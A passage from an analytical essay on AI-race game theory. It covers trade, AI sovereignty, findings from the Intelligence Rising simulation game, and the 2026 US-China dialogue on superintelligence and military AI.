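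Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so rising public concern doesn't reliably become policy. The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. Two of its writers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The formulas don't depend on this affiliation, but the 15% figure comes from the writers' own reading of expert surveys.

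### Where trade appears in recent models

These models mostly represent trade by a single number for the loser's share, which leaves out the income countries earn from each other during the race. According to Roussel and colleagues, the 2026 RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* accounts for returns on investment before AGI arrives and for states' beliefs about its costs and timing. A government that already earns a lot from AI has more to lose from a disaster or a rupture, but also more reason to keep investing.

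*AI Sovereignty* deals more directly with what countries get from abroad. In its diagram, a country that uses foreign models and data centres and recruits foreign workers can increase its AI capability for longer before it runs short of something. The paper also proposes measuring a country's AI sovereignty as the share of its computing power that it controls. A country with 80 units of its own and 20 rented abroad would have a sovereignty of 0.8. Renting another 20 would increase its total computing power but reduce its sovereignty to about 0.67. A government worried about being cut off might turn down the extra units, although a firm would take them. The diagram doesn't include estimates of how strong these effects are, so it doesn't show whether trade or rivalry would dominate.

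In a useful next model, each country would gain from trade with the other, lose those gains if trade broke down, and decide each year whether to keep trading or race. Copeland's theory of trade expectations suggests that this decision would depend heavily on how long the two governments expected the trade to last.

### What people do in simulated races

People don't always behave as game theory predicts, and simulation games let them try out choices that no government has faced. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

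Players usually form four teams, two representing governments, such as the United States and China, and two representing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep either choice secret. Teams also build up a budget and military, cyber and "soft" power (influence). A facilitator decides what each action achieves. If a team develops the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll adjusted for earlier safety research helps determine whether that AI is safe.

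The players mostly behaved like rivals. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements. No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered almost every such team the choice. Yet the games that went well nearly always involved coordination, and pausing before anyone had reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe.

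These results would worry anyone who hopes that players in a stag hunt will cooperate without outside help, but the game's rules explain some of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is "implicitly zero sum". Teams win partly by accumulating power, so the rules make them care about relative gains. American and Chinese companies in the game have no obvious income from each other that a conflict would destroy. After an agreement, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to comply or defect, which makes cheating easier to consider than it might be for a real government that has to persuade ministers, lawyers and the public.

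The evidence also comes from a narrow group. Three people who designed the game ran the sessions and identified the recurring patterns from memory and notes. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions were in Britain, the United States or online, and none of the listed locations was in China. Western players were generally more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The players cast as China tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as those cast as the United States, but this may reflect the players' own attitudes more than the Chinese government's.

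A better test would be to run the same game twice with similar players, once as it is and once with trade that benefits both countries every turn. If agreements lasted longer in the second version, that would be evidence that complementary industries restrain a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) nor Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026) could say what would count as an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios,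 supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more about its purpose in a speech on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them, partly to prevent misunderstandings. He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

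The US Commerce Department announced new limits on chips and rented computing three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The meeting was warm, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

In a television interview the next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI contributes to military decisions, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American side's account of the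 agreement, and it includes no way to check compliance. Checking would be unusually hard because an inspector would have to see how each country's armed forces give orders, and Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure prevents treaties.

These agreements are compatible with either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would still want a channel for reporting incidents, since neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. The channel requires little sacrifice, and neither government has to give up a lead. It benefits both, but it is poor evidence that they see AI development as a stag hunt.

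Exchanging testing practices could do more. If better methods halve the speed a team loses for a given level of safety, safety doubles in the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the risk falls from 75% to 50% when enmity is 1 and μ is 0.5. Halving enmity would have the same effect but may be harder to achieve. Sharing test results has a less certain effect, because each side learns from them how close the other is. When μ is 0.5, laboratories that already know their own strength face the same or lower risk if they also learn their rival's. If capability matters much more, the same knowledge can raise the risk, from 15% to 30% when μ is 3 and enmity is 1. But secrecy may make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

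The chip controls are better evidence of how the American government weighs relative gains. Suppose a chip sale is worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China. A government that counts only its own gains would allow the sale, and one with *k* above 0.5 would refuse it. But the same administration is negotiating lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, mostly farm products and consumer goods. Bessent calls the policy de-risking, not decoupling. This roughly fits Powell's argument, which implies that a government would worry a great deal about who gains more from chips but little about who gains more from soybeans.

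The United States doesn't have a single value of *k*, even for chips. American rules still allow licensed sales of the H200, and Bessent had to play down differences with the Commerce Secretary that he had voiced in public.

None of the terms announced in September or November limits how fast either country develops AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is behind has less reason to pause than the country ahead, so slowing down would be difficult for Chinese leaders even if they feared superintelligence.

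Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed to notify each other of very large training runs, or to delay releasing models that fail a shared test, each government would give up something that could help it win the race. Either agreement would be much better evidence of a stag hunt than an agreement to set up a hotline.
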